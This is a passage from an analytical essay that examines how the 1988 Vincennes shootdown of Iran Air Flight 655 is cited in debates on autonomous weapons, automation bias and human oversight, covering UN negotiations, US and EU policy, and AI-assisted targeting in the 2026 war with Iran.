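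Besides the missing radar emissions and the lack of any precedent for such an attack, Carlson pointed out to his tactical action officer that the aircraft was climbing, slow and well within range of his missiles. Rogers could have made all of these arguments. Carlson's judgment shows that a captain could believe the false identification and still see no reason to fire, which casts doubt on Crowe's claim that an assumed enemy had to be treated like an F-14.

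Carlson's circumstances were quite different, though. His ship was outside the gunfight and off the aircraft's path, and he had no petty officer calling out a descent. Because the aircraft was approaching another ship, a mistake about it also carried less risk for his own crew.

The comparison with the Sides also does not isolate the effect of Aegis. The Sides had its own radar contact, but a data link also gave it nearly the same tactical picture as the Vincennes. When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to fire, he wondered what he had missed. He reasoned that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team and "must know something I don't know." Carlson did not call Rogers to question the identification, and later accepted some responsibility for that. Like Admiral Less, he assumed that a ship with better equipment had better information.

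## How the case is used in debates on autonomous weapons and AI oversight

Carlson kept quiet partly because he assumed an Aegis cruiser had better information than he did. Diplomats and engineers now argue about how far people should defer to military computers, and writers with opposite views cite the Vincennes. Some use it to argue for tighter limits on automated weapons, because a human approved the launch and 290 people still died. Others use it to argue for more automation, because the computers had the right data and people made the mistakes.

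### The argument for tighter limits

The argument for tighter limits has five steps:

1. A captain with full authority had to approve the launch, and he did.
2. His decision was a mistake that killed 290 people.
3. A rule that requires only human approval therefore does not reliably prevent wrongful attacks.
4. As weapons become more automated, the person approving an attack has less time and information with which to catch an error.
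5. The law should therefore demand more than approval, and should forbid weapons that nobody can supervise properly.

Bode and Watts reach this conclusion from their study of air defence accidents. They want a treaty to write their test of meaningful control into law. The test requires operators to understand the targeting system and the situation, and to be able to question the system's choices. Bode and Watts also think operators should be able to abort an attack. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

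Rogers clearly fell short only in understanding the situation, and the errors came from his own crew. Nothing suggests that he misunderstood how Aegis worked, and the system did not select a target that he could have questioned. The case therefore supports the first three steps but not the fourth, which requires a machine error that a person failed to catch. The 2003 shootdown of a Tornado by a Patriot crew is a much better example, because the crew's software had labelled the aircraft a missile.

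Even the third step needs care, because one failure shows that approval can go wrong but not how often it works. The task force had challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown without bringing down an airliner.

The Vincennes case supports part of the fifth step. Rogers's approval failed as a safeguard because he heard false reports and had little to compare them with, and approval could fail in the same way if a computer supplied the false reports. That is a good reason to require accurate information from independent sources, but the case is not evidence that computers mislead commanders more often than petty officers do.

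Hew argues in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* that a command system can also undermine a commander's moral agency if it makes him handle information without understanding its meaning, or prevents him from finding out whether it is true. Hew compares the commander to the person in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols.

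The comparison fits Rogers only in part. He weighed what the reports meant and held fire once because of a missing radar signal, so he was not just matching symbols. He had trouble establishing whether the reports were true, but he could have asked someone to read the altitude again.

### The argument for more automation

The opposite argument also has five steps:

1. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian-type transponder code.
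2. People under stress reported a descending aircraft with a military code.
3. A machine feels no fear, and its designers can prevent it from ignoring data that contradict an earlier guess.
4. A machine acting on the recorded data would have held its fire.
5. Autonomous weapons could therefore avoid some of the mistaken killings that people commit.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for the third step in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He listed several possible advantages of robots, including freedom from the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment and from "scenario fulfillment", and used the Vincennes as his example of the latter. He wrote only that people believed scenario fulfillment had partly contributed to the shootdown, which fairly describes the evidence. Lucas (2021) cites Arkin's paper alongside Noel Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*,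 which opposed it in the same volume of the journal.

The first two steps are sound, and the third does not depend on the psychological theory being right. If the tactical information coordinator misread range as altitude, a computer would have avoided that mistake too. Aegis also never attached the stray military code to the airliner's track; the identification supervisor did that in his announcement. This is the best evidence from the shootdown for giving machines more of the work.

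But software can make this mistake even though it feels no fear, if its designers build a false expectation into it, as Patriot's designers did with the criteria that the Tornado's descent happened to match.

The fourth step is the weakest. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests that Aegis might have marked Flight 655 as friendly if the crew had used its automatic mode. It also states that the systems on other ships in the task force had automatically marked the aircraft as friendly. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the account of the nearest ship's captain, who thought he was watching an F-14 until about the time of the launch. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and none of the uncensored rules would have marked an airliner as friendly.

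Another problem is that, as The Cove defines automatic mode, a system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, so the result depends on what people have told it to attack. The crew of the Vincennes had orders to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The table applies four invented firing rules to the data Aegis recorded, assuming the system had followed the same order.

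| Rule for firing automatically at an assumed enemy | Result for Flight 655 | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is approaching, has ignored warnings and is within 20 nautical miles | Fires | Treats a silent airliner as an attacker |
| As above, and it is descending | Holds fire | Misses an attacker that stays level |
| As above, but with a military code on its track instead of a descent | Holds fire | Misses a military aircraft using only Mode III |
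| As above, but with radar emissions instead of a military code | Holds fire | Misses an attacker using television-guided missiles |

The first rule is close to the plan that Rogers announced to the admiral. A machine following it would have fired about 80 seconds before he did, because Rogers did not follow his plan when the aircraft reached 20 miles. The other rules would have spared the airliner, but each has a gap that commanders would have found hard to accept a year after the attack on the Stark. Somebody would have had to choose between these risks in advance, without knowing anything about the aircraft.

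A system trained only on the task force's records could have had a different problem. The task force had rarely challenged airliners, so the system could have learned that a challenged aircraft is almost never an airliner, even though many airliners flew in the area.

A machine with better information might well have identified Flight 655. It could have matched the transponder code to a flight plan, allowed for the late departure and detected the steady climb. But the Navy had not given its ships a list of civilian codes, which a machine would have needed as much as the crew did. With that list on a clear display, Rogers might also have identified the flight. The case therefore supports giving people better information as much as it supports replacing them.

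According to The Cove, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was in an approved air corridor and transmitting friendly codes when an Iranian crew shot it down in 2020, killing 176 people. The article again suggests that automatic mode might have prevented the mistake. But the codes help only if the crew or the system uses them, and the article does not show that the Iranian system could have done so correctly.

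An autonomous weapon might stay calm and still fail to make such distinctions reliably. *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that such a weapon can usually attack within the laws of war, but calls this "a contestable assumption". The Cove article recommends keeping a human check in every mode.

### Changing how militaries develop software

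In *Machine Failing*, Ding uses the case to support a third policy, that armed forces should involve operators throughout software development. Under the "waterfall" method, developers fix the requirements early and operators mostly comment during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding prefers repeated rounds of feedback and argues that this approach reduces risk, citing software that the US military used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

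This policy fits the Vincennes case better than either argument about autonomy. Operators could have told designers early that they needed to see altitude on the shared map, or that an IFF range gate should follow the selected aircraft. Ding also objects to investigators who count software as sound whenever it meets its specification, and Fogarty's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" is open to that objection. But better software development would not have changed the labelling order or kept the ship out of a gunfight.

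*人機團隊誤判的省思* (2019), an article on the website of Taiwan's defence ministry, also presents the case as a lesson for developers of decision technology. It points out that Rogers had the best air-defence equipment of the time but worked from false information about the aircraft's path. It oversimplifies the transponder's role by treating Mode III as a civilian signal, when military aircraft used it too.

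### What the UN negotiations have produced

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting possible rules. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

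The draft recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system could carry out by itself. It also called for states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable interfaces, and train people in what the weapons can and cannot do. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, an earlier version from May 2025 referred to measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias.

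Few of these provisions would have covered the Vincennes. The draft concerned systems that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention, and on 3 July people identified and selected the target and ordered the engagement. The draft also would not cover a modern system that only recommends targets to an officer. It would probably have covered the ship's Phalanx guns in automatic mode.

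The wording on automation bias was also weak, because states only "should" act on it. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked negotiators to make the measures in that section requirements by removing an introductory phrase that set them apart from states' legal obligations.

Shortly before the expert group agreed on its final report in early September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. Its later summary, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), reports that the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgment but no longer refers to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The summary does not list automation bias among the deletions, which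 suggests but does not prove that the measure on it survived.

Explainability and traceability matter for the problem Rogers had, because a commander who can trace a claim to its source can find out whether three reports are based on the same reading.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, shows that governments still disagreed widely. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons had advantages that could reduce harm. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Neither country mentioned the Vincennes in its statement, nor did Britain or China. Mostly individual writers cite the case in this debate.

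On 21 November, governments agreed in Geneva to open a path towards an international pact on autonomous weapons, although the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

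### American policy and the EU AI Act

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more widely than the UN draft. It isn't binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It asks states to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand the systems well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Those people would include an officer reviewing recommended targets.

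Training may not be enough, since it only partly reduced errors among Skitka's students. The West Point cadets did better, which is encouraging, but that study could not show that their training was the cause.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, a Defense Department directive reissued in 2023, still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. Vice President J.D. Vance went further in a speech to Air Force Academy graduates, saying that military personnel must have the final say on AI-assisted targeting decisions, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Military leaders have given similar assurances, though Task & Purpose reports that the extent of AI's role remains fluid. The Vincennes would have met Vance's standard because Rogers had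 the final say.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, policing and border control. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not govern a ship's combat system.

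*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the clause for focusing on the companies that provide AI, when a system's design and the conditions of its use can also cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias. The Vincennes case supports the concern about conditions of use. The crew worked on a crowded voice circuit and with a default label that marked the aircraft as hostile, and no warning from the manufacturer would have changed either.

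The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Anyone relying on the clause will need to check the amended timetable.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents distinguished much less between other military uses of AI. Systems that advise a human may therefore attract less political pressure for rules, although their errors can be just as deadly.

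### The Vincennes and the 2026 war with Iran

The shootdown has become newly relevant because the US used AI to help choose targets in Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. The West Point researchers write that, before the war in Iran, one Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting operation that had used more than 2,000 people.

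Much of the concern is about a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it was unclear whether AI had played any part, and quotes a researcher who warns that people reviewing targets may rely too much on the system. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found it unclear how much human oversight there was in Iran. Without knowing what the system recommended and what the reviewers could see, nobody can classify the strike as a case of automation bias.

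In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) connects the school strike with the Vincennes. The article calls automation bias "a primary cause" of the shootdown and states that Aegis "mislabeled" the airliner with a fighter's icon. It adds that the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the size difference between the two kinds of aircraft. But an operator supplied the F-14 label, and the ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size.

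Two weeks later, the West Point study cited the same shootdown as an example of the opposite failing, claiming that the crew rejected a correct identification. The two accounts cannot both be true, and the ship's records support neither.

Crootof's policy argument holds despite the error because it depends more on institutions than on operators' psychology. Crootof blames the Pentagon for abandoning a programme to reduce civilian harm, for which it had hired about 166 people, and calls for better targeting procedures and compensation for victims. Crootof also cites research attributing half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The Vincennes is a reasonable example of the institutional problem, since the Navy sent a crew into busy airspace with poor information about civil flights.

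*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn human supervision into "rubber-stamping". Rogers's refusal to fire at 20 miles makes the Vincennes shootdown poor evidence for this claim, though it may be true of some systems.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. It suggests that the American commander, Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces had reached this goal, but it quotes him saying only that work which once took hours or days now takes seconds. As a rough illustration, 20 people sharing 1,000 decisions an hour equally would have 72 seconds for each, about a third of the time Rogers had for one aircraft. However, Rogers was also fighting boats, and many tactical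 decisions are not decisions to strike.

### What carries over to systems that recommend targets

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. It separately discusses software that processes intelligence, software that recommends targets, and weapons that attack by themselves. Aegis on 3 July was closest to the first kind, because it gathered and displayed data and left people to interpret it.

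The danger of counting one source twice, as with the Forrestal's apparent confirmation of the F-14, applies to all three. If two targeting programs draw on the same outdated database, their agreement may add no evidence. A reviewer needs to know where each piece of evidence came from, not just how many programs support the recommendation.

Doubt can also disappear as information moves between people and screens, as may have happened when an operator typed the "F-14" label. A targeting system could create a similar problem by labeling a building a military site without showing how uncertain that judgment is or how old the evidence is.

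Decisions made before an engagement also matter. The order to assume that Iranian tracks were hostile left the airliner's pilot to show that his plane was not a threat, though he did not know he had to. Commanders can create a similar burden by accepting a low level of confidence from a targeting system. The West Point researchers write that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that reviewers had only seconds to decide. In their view, its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

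Aegis did not recommend an attack, so the Vincennes case cannot show how often officers accept a machine's bad recommendation. The Tornado shootdown and experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice are better evidence on that point.

Checking a recommendation may also be harder than checking a measurement. An officer who doubted the reported descent could have checked it against a single number on a read-out. If software recommends a building as a target after combining images, intercepted messages and other data, the reviewer may have no equivalent number and may be unable to reconstruct how the software reached its result.

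The time pressure also differs. Rogers thought his crew might die if he waited. Planners deciding whether to strike a fixed building can often wait for another photograph or a newer map, so they have less excuse for acting on poor information. If they have only seconds, it may be because somebody has set a goal for how fast they work rather than because an enemy is approaching.

A system that recommends thousands of targets also creates a problem of scale that the Vincennes crew did not face. If 98 per cent of 5,000 recommendations were correct and reviewers caught half of the errors, they would still approve 50 wrong targets. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of errors but might make reviewers less likely to notice those that remain. A review of earlier experiments, cited in the West Point study, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate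 than with aids whose accuracy varied.
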